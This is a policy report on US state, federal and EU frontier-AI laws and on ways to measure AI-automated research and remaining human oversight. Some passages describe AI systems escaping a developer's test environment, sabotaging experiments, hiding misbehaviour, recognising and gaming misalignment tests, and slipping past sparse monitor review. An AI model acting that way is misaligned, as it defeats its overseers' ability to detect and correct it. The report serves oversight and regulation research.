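|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ training operations; revenue above $500 million | 15 days | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
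| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 2027; safety frameworks and audits January 2028 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ training operations; no revenue cut-off | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice, depending on the harm | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

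### What the three states require

California's SB 53 came first, taking effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York's legislature originally passed a tougher version of the RAISE Act, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. An amendment, which LegiPlex (2026) dates to 27 March 2026, then brought the Act much closer to SB 53.

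The three statutes now share most of their definitions, nearly word for word. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual steps of arithmetic), including any later training by the developer. Anyone who has trained or started to train such a model is a frontier developer. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* notes that New York previously used computing power to decide which developers counted as large.

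Most of the duties, and all of the civil penalties for breaking them, apply only to large frontier developers. A company that raised billions of dollars from investors, sold nothing and spent the money on automated AI R&D would have to report serious incidents and, if it released a model, publish a basic notice. But it would not have to write a safety framework, and the state could not fine it for failing to report. A revenue cut-off protects small businesses, but it is a poor way to identify laboratories that mainly use their AI themselves.

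A large frontier developer has to publish a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risk. The framework must say which capability thresholds the developer uses, what it does when a model reaches one, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The developer must review the framework every year, and it has 30 days to publish and justify any important change. It must also follow the framework and can face a penalty if it doesn't. But the developer still chooses the thresholds, and a vague framework is easier to follow than a demanding one.

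Illinois also requires an annual outside audit, which the other two states do not. Under the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the auditor mainly checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own framework.

### How far the state laws cover internal use

All three states' laws cover internal use to some extent. A large developer's framework has to explain how the developer reviews risks before using a model "extensively internally". It must also address the risk that a model used internally gets around the people or software overseeing it. Every three months, the developer sends the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

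The developer can propose a different timetable for these summaries. In New York and Illinois the state agency must agree to it, whereas in California the developer only has to choose a reasonable one and notify the state in writing. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records laws in all three states. Secrecy makes sense for details that could help someone steal or misuse a model, but it also prevents outsiders from judging the quality of the summaries.

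The public learns most from the transparency report, which a large developer must publish when it deploys a new frontier model. The report summarises the risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. However, the statutes define deployment as making a model available to someone outside the company, so the internal system that did so much of Anthropic's R&D in August would not need a transparency report of its own unless the company released it.

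Loss of control appears in the laws as a form of catastrophic risk. The definition covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight;
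- evade the control of its developer or user.

The statutes do not list automated AI R&D as a danger. A developer could treat it as a cause of the dangers they do list, and a careful one would. But the statutes do not require a company to report that AI systems now do most of its research, or that they have found a way to halve the cost of training. If research sped up tenfold without an accident, the developer might have to report only what its own risk assessments happened to cover.

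The state laws do not treat every loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident. In July 2026, when several members of Congress introduced a federal bill, Representative Erin Houchin said in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that an advanced AI system had just broken out of "its own developer's testing environment". Under the state laws, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A break-out that injures nobody would normally count only if the model had deceived its developer to defeat the controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Even then, the developer could leave it unreported if it happened in a test designed to provoke that behaviour.

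The federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would remove the requirement that someone be hurt for an event to count as an incident. It would cover any loss of control of a frontier model and any theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. This is a better rule for research-capable systems because a loss of control that hurts no one may be the best warning anyone gets.

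Employees are another source of warnings. California and Illinois forbid developers from punishing staff who work on these risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the authorities. These employees can report a risky internal project even if the company has not classified it as an incident. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

### Whether a state can stop development

From January 2027, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file with the state. Illinois has copied this rule. The statement mostly names the company, its main owners and its contact people. The rule resembles a licence requirement, but the office that receives the statement has no express power to reject it on the grounds that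 a model is dangerous.

New York can charge a company $1,000 a day for failing to file. That is $365,000 a year, or less than 0.1 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company the rule covers. The attorney general can seek larger penalties for breaches of the reporting duties, but even $3 million is a small sum for a company that spends billions on training. These laws probably influence developers more through the embarrassment of a public case and the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

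New York's law could become stronger over time because the new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules and consider further reporting requirements without a new statute. The office might use this power to ask how much of a company's AI research is automated. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no comparable general power.

### The European Union's rules

The EU AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk", meaning risks large enough to affect the EU as a whole. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. A developer that puts a model on the market, which the Act calls a provider, must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition or of learning that it will.

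Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. More of this information goes to regulators than to the public. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts this with SB 53, which requires developers to publish their transparency reports.

The Act gives little detail on how to do these things, so a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, provides it. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter agree to write a risk framework and to give the Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time they release it. The chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks, including loss of control, and lists the ability to automate AI R&D among the capabilities that could create systemic risk. None of the three American statutes mentions that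 ability. The Code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act, but it can propose its own way of doing so.

The EU AI Act's coverage of internal use is weaker because of an exemption for research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on AI systems and models before anyone places them on the market or puts them into service. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

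Suppose a developer finishes a model in January, uses it to write training code until July, and then starts selling access to it in Europe. From July, the EU AI Act requires the developer to assess the model's systemic risks, including those that stem from its development. Before then, most of the Act's duties for such models do not apply, although the developer may already have to notify the European Commission. If the developer never puts the model on the European market, the Act's research and development exemption could cover the whole project.

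According to one of the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, the duties should not apply to a company's own model when the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to supplying a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A regulator could argue that a model which builds the next commercial model is essential to a product, so the duties apply. The developer would answer that the exemption in the Act's articles protects exactly this kind of development. The developer has the easier case, because recitals help to interpret the articles of a law but cannot override them.

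The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and carry out its own evaluations, if necessary with access to a model's source code. It can require a provider to reduce a serious risk, and it can restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn from the European market. A company with worldwide turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

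These powers would let the Commission stop sales of a dangerous model in Europe, but not order a developer to end a training run or switch off the agents doing its research. Losing the European market would be expensive, so the threat might still change what a company does in its laboratory. The threat would have much less effect on a company that wanted the model mainly for its own research.

### When a better algorithm beats the cut-off

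Suppose a company trained its last model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, five times the American cut-off. Its agents then discover an algorithm that achieves the same capability with a tenth of the computing. The next model needs only 5 × 10²⁵ operations, half the cut-off.

In California and New York the company would still be a frontier developer, because it has trained a frontier model before. That makes little difference, because the framework, incident reports, internal-use summaries and transparency reports have to cover only the company's *frontier* models. None of them would be required for the new model. To avoid these duties, the company would have to train the new model from scratch rather than adjust its old one, since the computing for the original training run would still count.

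The gap will not open in every case. If the old model took more than 10²⁷ operations to train, its replacement would still be above the threshold after a tenfold saving. Most leading developers would also rather use the savings to train a better model than to make a cheaper copy of their current one. The larger problem is that once the algorithm spreads, many more companies behind the leaders could afford a model as capable as last year's best, and the state laws might apply to none of them.

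Legislators still have a good reason to base the cut-offs on the amount of computing used in training. A developer knows roughly what that amount will be before training begins, but it learns what a model can do only by testing it afterwards. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the cut-offs every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check this. New York's office will make annual recommendations from 2028, and the Illinois agency from 2029. In all three states, the legislature would have to act for the cut-offs to change.

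The FRONTIER Act would let a federal official raise the cut-off by regulation, but not lower it. Under section 3(f), the official would have to consider advances in algorithms and choose the level that best captures the models posing catastrophic risk. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the cut-off, which the official could not do, so the tenfold saving would make the federal cut-off ineffective too. Congress could fix this by replacing "increase" with "adjust".

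The EU rules are less affected by such savings. The new model would still use five times the computing power at which the Act presumes systemic risk. If another tenfold saving took a later model below that threshold, the Commission could still designate it as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, autonomy or reach. The Commission can also change the threshold through secondary legislation, which the European Parliament or the member states can block. Because of this flexibility, developers can't be sure that a small training run will keep them out of the strictest rules.

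### Federal law in place of state law

Two federal proposals, the FRONTIER Act and a draft called the Great American AI Act, would displace some of the state laws. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor the FRONTIER Act, which the House referred to committee on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

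Section 9 would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of statute Section 9 targets. States would keep their general laws, their protections for minors and their rules for the businesses and people who use AI. They would therefore keep most of their laws on deepfakes, hiring and chatbots but lose much of their authority over the companies that build frontier models.

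Supporters of a single national rule want to avoid what Representative Scott Peters calls a "fifty-state patchwork". The lawyers Pozza, Scott and White give the example of incident reports, which New York requires within 72 hours and California within 15 days. The problem could grow if more states passed their own laws. A developer trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest state can in practice set the rule for everyone, including people who had no vote there. The federal government also has intelligence that no state has, and it would be the one to negotiate with China.

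The patchwork is still small, however. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three statutes use the same core template, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) says they already amount to essentially a national framework. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours will also meet California's deadline. All three laws also let developers follow an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule instead, once the state has approved it. Illinois will approve one only if it comes with outside audits.

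Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes California as filling a gap left by the stalled federal debate. New York then went ahead with its own law despite a White House order that sought to limit state AI laws through lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. That order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, but an act of Congress could displace the state laws all at once. The result would then depend heavily on whether the federal government enforced the replacement.

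The FRONTIER Act offers a lot in exchange. It would raise the maximum penalty to $1 million per violation per day, require annual audits, and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a power no state has under current laws. Its main duties would apply to companies with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years, including some research-heavy companies that state laws don't cover. State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports and sue over violations, which would help if federal officials lost interest.

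On paper, a frontier developer would face stricter rules under the FRONTIER Act than under the state laws it replaced. The case for keeping the state laws would be much stronger if a federal bill removed them and put little in their place. Under the Act, developers would have up to a year after enactment to publish their federal frameworks, and the first federal audits would have the same deadline. If section 9 applied immediately, California's existing duties could end before their federal replacements began. Congress could avoid this by leaving each state duty in place until the matching federal one starts. It could also make the federal rules a minimum that states can exceed, but developers would then lose the uniformity that is their main reason for wanting a federal law.

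## Measuring and reporting how much AI research is done by AI

None of the three state laws requires a frontier developer to report how much of its research is done by AI. California's Government Operations Agency has recommended requiring this reporting, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic already publishes some figures voluntarily. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) gives a longer list of what companies could report, with 14 metrics for companies, governments and outside researchers to track.

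The share of research work that AI systems do, the speed of AI progress, and the amount of human oversight that remains are easy to confuse. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, with five weeks of programming and five weeks of waiting for a large experiment to run. If AI agents did all the programming almost instantly, research would go only about twice as fast, because the experiment would still need five weeks on the chips. Under Amdahl's law, the time taken by the other parts of a process limits how much speeding up one part can help.

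The example also leaves open whether anyone checks the agents' code. If a company stopped reviewing code, it would work a little faster and know much less about what its agents had done, but the share of work done by AI would barely change.

### The share of work done by AI

Companies already publish how well their models do on tests of research skills, such as repeating published experiments. These tests are cheap and can give early warning, since a model has to be able to do a task before a company can hand it over. But most cover software engineering, and real research has vaguer goals and takes longer. Chan and colleagues also suggest controlled trials in which people, AI systems, and people working with AI systems all attempt the same tasks. If the AI systems did better alone than with people, people would no longer be adding much to those tasks. Such trials are expensive because skilled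 engineers have to take part.

A company could use software to record how its researchers spend their time. A shift from writing code to instructing agents and reviewing their output would be strong evidence of automation. However, the software would miss the thinking researchers do away from their desks, and employees may object to screen monitoring.

Accounting data is easier to collect. One of the 14 metrics is the capital share of AI R&D, which is the percentage of R&D spending that goes on computing. A company that spends $4 billion on computing for R&D and $1 billion on staff and other R&D costs has a capital share of 80 per cent. Replacing researchers with agents would raise the share, but it would also rise, to 89 per cent, if the company doubled its computing budget to train a bigger model without automating anything. Chan and colleagues would therefore combine the metric with a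 breakdown of how the company uses its computing power. If the part used by internal agents grew relative to the part used to serve customers, automation would be the more likely explanation.

The number of researchers a company employs can understate how much of its research is automated. As long as AI systems can't do everything, the people who do the remaining tasks become more valuable, so a company could hire more researchers even while automating most of what researchers used to do.

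The companies' own figures don't closely follow any of these proposals. Pistillo and colleagues collected the Anthropic and OpenAI figures below, and the Google figure comes from Chan and colleagues.

| Company and date | Figure | What the company counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2026 | 26% of AI R&D, up from under 1% in February | Tasks that Claude "leads" (AL4) |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | More than 90% of code | Code merged into Anthropic's codebase that Claude wrote |
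| OpenAI, November 2026 | 5.7 to 1 | Workdays of agent effort for each human workday in its research organisation |
| Google, early 2026 | 50% of new code | AI-generated code at the company as a whole |

Nobody can rank the three companies from this table. Google's figure includes a lot of software unrelated to AI research. OpenAI's ratio means that agents supplied 85 per cent of all workdays, but that counts in full any days spent on approaches that failed. OpenAI also publishes its agents' success rate in each category of task. It uses the same list of tasks as Anthropic but doesn't report automation levels, so the two companies can't be compared on that list either.

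Anthropic's rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent is the most informative of these figures, because it uses a defined scale and covers two dates. In this figure, "leads" means AL4, where people still supervise the work and approve the result. Pistillo and colleagues present the rise as a sign that agents are taking over high-level decisions such as safety assessments and whether to deploy a model. That definition doesn't support their interpretation, and elsewhere in the same report they say people still make the consequential decisions.

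Pistillo and colleagues argue more convincingly that an overall percentage doesn't show how AI-led work is spread across projects. Anthropic would report roughly the same number whether Claude led 26 per cent of the tasks in every project or every task in about a quarter of the projects. In the first case, people are closely involved in all of Anthropic's research. In the second, the projects Claude leads may run from idea to result with people doing little more than approving them. Pistillo and colleagues want developers to report a level for each category of task and to flag any line of research in which AI leads every step.

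### The speed of AI progress

The most direct measure of speed among the 14 metrics is compute efficiency, meaning how much less computing a developer needs each year to reach a given score. If a result that took 10²⁶ operations last year takes half as many this year, efficiency has doubled. The state laws let a developer keep quiet about agents that halve the computing it needs for training, which it could not do if it had to report this figure. But the figure would not show whether the agents or the staff had made the discovery. It also shows little about the best score a developer can reach, which might stay the same while scores it has already reached take less computing.

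Chan and colleagues particularly want companies to compare safety research with research that makes models more capable. Safety is harder to measure than most capabilities, so AI systems may speed up safety research less. If AI made a company's capabilities teams three times as fast but its safety teams only slightly faster, the company would be falling behind on safety.

Asking staff is the easiest way to make this comparison, but their answers are unreliable. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, the level of detail in its questions and the way Anthropic framed them. Earlier METR research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to this kind of question.

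The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model estimated they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, they had given half that figure for Claude Mythos 5. METR's best estimate is that the company's overall pace of progress has roughly doubled. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because people answered with little effort and because one person's gain doesn't speed up a company by the same amount.

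### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its assessment on 5 November. Anthropic gave METR data on training, computing power and the scores of unreleased models, and let it interview staff.

The central calculation uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, the index for Anthropic's models has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

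That interval describes the uncertainty within a single calculation. METR's overall conclusion was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. Across that range, the extra progress from a year of work runs from less than four months to two years.

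Anthropic had reported 1.7 in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released, three of which finished training between July and October. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The internal data weakens that argument, which is a good reason to require reports on models before release.

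METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. Progress had risen to 1.9 times its old rate, so on a simple reading AI contributed about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and Anthropic would have reached roughly 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help. Most of the help came from models assisting researchers, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. It found no evidence of major bottlenecks that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its view of bottlenecks several times during the assessment and had no confidence in this conclusion.

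Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

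The road-map argument is a reasonable one against publication, because a way of using agents that doubled the pace at one company might well do the same for its rivals. It is much weaker as a reason to withhold evidence from a government reviewer who has to keep it confidential. Accepting it also leaves the company to decide which evidence about its own risks the public may see. Pistillo and colleagues point to another limit on the assessment. METR had planned to verify how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety, but this check was dropped partway through.

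METR compared the risk report that Anthropic published in August with a private version and other internal data. It found that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration in AI development at the company at the time, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

There are good reasons to doubt that Anthropic's research has doubled in speed. The index consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check, and a company may improve faster on the benchmarks it watches than on anything else. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were good at engineering and bad at research judgement, so an index like this could rise quickly while judgement hardly improved. The estimate also depends on the baseline, and METR accepts that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate was 12 points a year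 instead of 10, a gain of 19 points would mean that progress sped up by a factor of only 1.6.

A single, much larger model can also cause a jump that looks like a new trend. METR's confidence about training compute addresses this possibility, but outsiders cannot check its judgment. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's own staff disagreed about some of the evidence. METR depends on donations and takes no payment from AI companies for its work, although they give it free access to models.

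According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which helps its credibility. METR also notes that its estimate could turn out too low if AI takes over more research tasks and speeds up progress further. Anthropic has probably sped up, since even the bottom of METR's overall range, 1.3, is above 1. It is much less certain whether Anthropic has doubled its pace and how much of the increase comes from AI.

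### The human oversight that remains

Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as the difference between the oversight a research process needs and the oversight it gets. If agents write ten times as much code and staff review the same amount as before, the gap grows. Automation can also narrow the gap, because agents leave detailed logs, companies can monitor them continuously in a way that employees would not accept, and researchers who no longer write code have more time to check it.

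Several of the 14 metrics bear on this gap:

- **Permission lists** set out which actions agents may take without approval, such as changing important code or starting a training run. They are fairly easy to compile, but a person who approves everything within seconds provides little oversight.
- **Surveys of major decisions** would ask, each time a company approved something like a large training run, whether AI had proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made the recommendation that people adopted.
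- **Defect reviews** would take a random sample of AI-generated code and analysis, and record whether a person had checked each item, what was wrong with it and how long the fault went unnoticed.
- **Subversion incidents** are cases in which an AI system tried to sabotage an experiment, hide misbehaviour or manipulate a test result during real work. A low count is hard to interpret, because it could mean that the systems behaved well or that the company failed to catch them.
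- **Sabotage exercises** would instruct an AI system to misbehave in a realistic copy of the company's research environment and measure how often the safeguards caught it.
- **Misalignment tests** measure how far a model tends to deceive its developers or cheat on tasks. Models increasingly recognise such tests and change their behaviour, so the results may look better than they should.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* focuses on the same problem. Pistillo and colleagues work at Apollo Research, which has tested the AI monitors that Anthropic and OpenAI use. They use "handoff" to mean the gradual delegation of AI R&D to agents inside a company, and they divide it into the delegation of work, review and decisions. They think agents already do most of the work and are rapidly taking over the review, while people still make the most important decisions. Their main worry is that an agent with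 goals its developer did not intend could influence the training of its successor and sabotage the tests that might reveal those goals.

People already review only a tiny part of what agents do. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, AI monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity each week. They flag one or two in every thousand, so the platform must produce 50 to 100 million records a week. People read about 50 of the flagged records, which is one in 2,000 of those flagged and at most one in a million of all records. At OpenAI, published figures imply that monitors passed between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 records of agents' coding work to people.

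These proportions are less alarming than they sound, because nobody could read 50 million records a week and most of them are presumably routine. It matters more whether the few that people read include the dangerous ones.

Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws to measure how many go undetected. A company might hide 100 harmful code changes among the work of its agents without telling the reviewers where they were. If the monitors flagged 90 of them and staff noticed two of the others, the miss rate would be 8 per cent. American airport security similarly projects images of fake weapons onto the X-ray screens that staff are watching, and clinical laboratories have to process samples whose correct results only the examiner knows.

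The proposed miss rate counts flaws that neither the monitors nor the people identify. Taken literally, this means a flaw counts as caught once a monitor flags it, even if the flag is one of the 99,950 that no person opens that week. A stricter version would count a flaw as caught only if somebody fixed it. Even then, the measured miss rate might be too low, because people and AI systems are both more careful when they suspect a test. Measuring it would still improve on current practice. Anthropic has said that it did not extensively test the steps in which AI summarises the flags and people review them, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

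Their other measure of review is the time from an agent's action to a person fixing the problem. It has three parts: the wait until a monitor flags the action, the wait until a person looks at the flag, and the time that person needs to deal with it. OpenAI described an incident in September in which the monitor flagged a problem within 15 minutes and a person started reviewing it three minutes later. Stopping the run took another two and a half hours. Hiring more reviewers would have done little to shorten that delay, because a reviewer was already working on the incident for most of it.

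A surge of flags could make the delays much longer. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags at a company whose staff review 50 a week. Clearing the backlog would take 100 weeks, or almost two years, and the agents could cause further trouble in the meantime.

The arithmetic is correct, but the example assumes that a person has to read every flag and that nobody works faster in an emergency. Anthropic already gets 20 times as many flags every week and uses AI systems to filter them. If filtering removed 99 per cent of the 5,000, people would have 50 left to read, which is one week's work. If the company moved enough staff to review ten times as many flags a week, it could read all 5,000 in ten weeks. Stopping the agents would also keep the backlog from growing. The danger is greatest if the company keeps the agents running and relies on the filter, because the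 filter may have the same blind spots as the agents. A good report would therefore give the number of flags that AI systems resolved on their own and how long people took to review the rest.

To assess how decisions are made, Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring how much computing power agents can use on experiments without asking anyone, and whether agents have ever made a decision that the company had reserved for people. They would also send deliberately bad proposals to the people who approve major decisions and count how many those people reject. In one recent trial they cite, 86 per cent of the time people chose the option that their AI agent had secretly been told to favour. If senior staff at a developer followed their agents as often, requiring a person to approve every large training run would achieve very little.

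### Problems with compulsory reporting

Once a government attaches consequences to a number, companies have a reason to manipulate it. The line between AL3 and AL4, for example, depends on how closely people direct the work. If a company had to accept an audit once half of its research reached AL4, it could ask engineers to approve a few more intermediate steps and report AL3 for much the same work. It could also shorten its review times by making its monitors less sensitive, so that there are fewer flags to review. Planted flaws would help expose this, because less sensitive monitors would miss more of them. A government should therefore ask for review times together with figures on how many planted flaws the monitors miss.

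Companies may also want to exaggerate, since a high level of automation impresses investors and job applicants, so someone outside the company has to check the data. Pistillo and colleagues want independent assessors, government officials or both to do the checking. They propose that the US government's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence quickly draw up a common standard, so that every company measures the same things.

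Trade secrets are a harder problem, because the most useful figures tend to be the most sensitive. Chan and colleagues expect companies to be fairly willing to publish benchmark scores and staff surveys, which are weak evidence of what happens in practice. They expect much more resistance to disclosing how companies divide their computing power and how far AI influences major decisions, because rivals could learn a lot from both.

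One solution is to report those figures to the government in confidence and publish only an average for the industry. With so few frontier developers, an average could hide what the public needs to know. If AI led 10 per cent of the research at two companies and 70 per cent at a third, the published figure would be an unremarkable 30 per cent. The government would see the difference if it received each company's figures separately and had staff who could interpret them.

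Some measures of AI's share of research will soon stop being useful. Claude already writes more than 90 per cent of the code that Anthropic merges, so that figure can't rise much further, however much the company's research changes. Measures of volume have no upper limit, but they become meaningless at large scales. For its work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours. They generated 130 billion tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person would need around 3,500 to 4,500 years to read them full-time. At that scale, any comparison between human and AI output will show AI doing nearly everything, whether or not people still make the important choices.

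Neither paper proposes a value at which a government should act. Suppose a law required official approval for new training runs once a developer's progress had reached twice its earlier speed. METR's estimate of 1.9 would fall just below that limit. But the confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so even after 11 weeks of unusually good access, METR could not have established whether the developer needed approval.

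A fixed limit might also come too late. Chan and colleagues warn that AI systems could do nearly all of the research while progress still depended on people for one task, such as choosing what to work on. Automating that task might speed up progress dramatically but raise the reported share only slightly, perhaps from 97 to 100 per cent. Most of their metrics also describe automation that has already happened, so there could be little time to respond to a worrying figure.

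Uncertain figures can more easily justify a closer inspection than a halt to a company's research. If the time to fix flagged problems doubled within three months, for instance, a regulator could send assessors to find out why. A false alarm would mean a few weeks of answering questions for the company, so the regulator could set a low threshold for inspection.

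## Company thresholds and promises to stop

Frontier developers already set their own limits for automated AI R&D, usually as conditional commitments. The developer names an ability that would make a model more dangerous, tests its models for it, and promises to add certain safeguards or stop once a model has it. For example, under a 2025 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could deploy a model if the model's abilities fell well short of the next threshold or if the company had already put the stronger safeguards in place.

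A company can promise early on to stop at a threshold, when keeping the promise costs almost nothing, and it doesn't have to predict when a dangerous model will arrive. It is harder for the company to decide whether it has reached the threshold later, when stopping would be expensive.

### Three thresholds for AI research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July 2026. The table compares it with the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules.

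| Company | Threshold for AI R&D | How the company judges it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost; or AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automation | Capability trends, forecasts and judgement; no fixed test | More logging, security research, alignment tests and published risk reports; a delay only in certain competitive situations |
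| OpenAI | *High:* like giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. *Critical:* a superhuman AI research scientist, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Automated tests, then closer study by experts | *High:* stronger security. *Critical:* a halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | *Acceleration:* use of AI has substantially sped up AI progress. *Automation:* AI could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost | Regular early-warning tests, which set off an alert before a model reaches the threshold | Stronger security, and a review of the safety argument before release or large-scale internal use |

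The thresholds are far apart. METR estimates that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace, which would put it close to its own speed threshold but well short of the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's Critical level. OpenAI makes the firmest promise of the three, but if it took a month to notice a fivefold speed-up, it would already have made five months of progress at the 2024 pace.

All three companies' policies allow them to take rivals' actions into account. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and Google DeepMind says its measures may depend on what others adopt.

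Anthropic gives the most detailed definition of speed. It counts progress as doubled when one year brings as much as two years would at the baseline rate. Doubling researchers' productivity isn't enough. Suppose a normal year triples both the computing used in training and the efficiency of the algorithms, which together multiply "effective" computing by nine. Two such years multiply it by 81, so progress would count as doubled if effective computing grew 81-fold in one year, not 18-fold.

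The new rate must be double the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI. It must also be double the fastest pace Anthropic has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Finally, even greater acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

In July, Anthropic clarified that a steady or slowing overall rate of progress would not meet the definition. If easy discoveries ran out and progress would have fallen to half its old speed without AI, AI could double the pace and only bring it back to where it was, which would not cross the threshold. Anthropic reasons that the slowdown and AI's contribution might keep cancelling out. This makes sense for a threshold meant to detect the start of runaway progress, but it would miss a company that had handed most of its research to agents while progress stayed level.

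### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

In October 2024, Anthropic updated its policy and described its core commitment as not training or deploying models without measures that kept risks below acceptable levels. On 24 February 2026, it replaced that policy with one that separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry.

The recommendations are much tougher. A developer that reaches the AI R&D threshold should make a strong argument that even a leading government's hackers could not steal and misuse its models to cause a catastrophe. The argument should also cover malicious insiders, including the company's chief executive. Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting these recommendations unilaterally.

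Anthropic justifies the change by describing a collective action problem. If one developer stopped to improve its safeguards while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but seems likely enough to prepare for.

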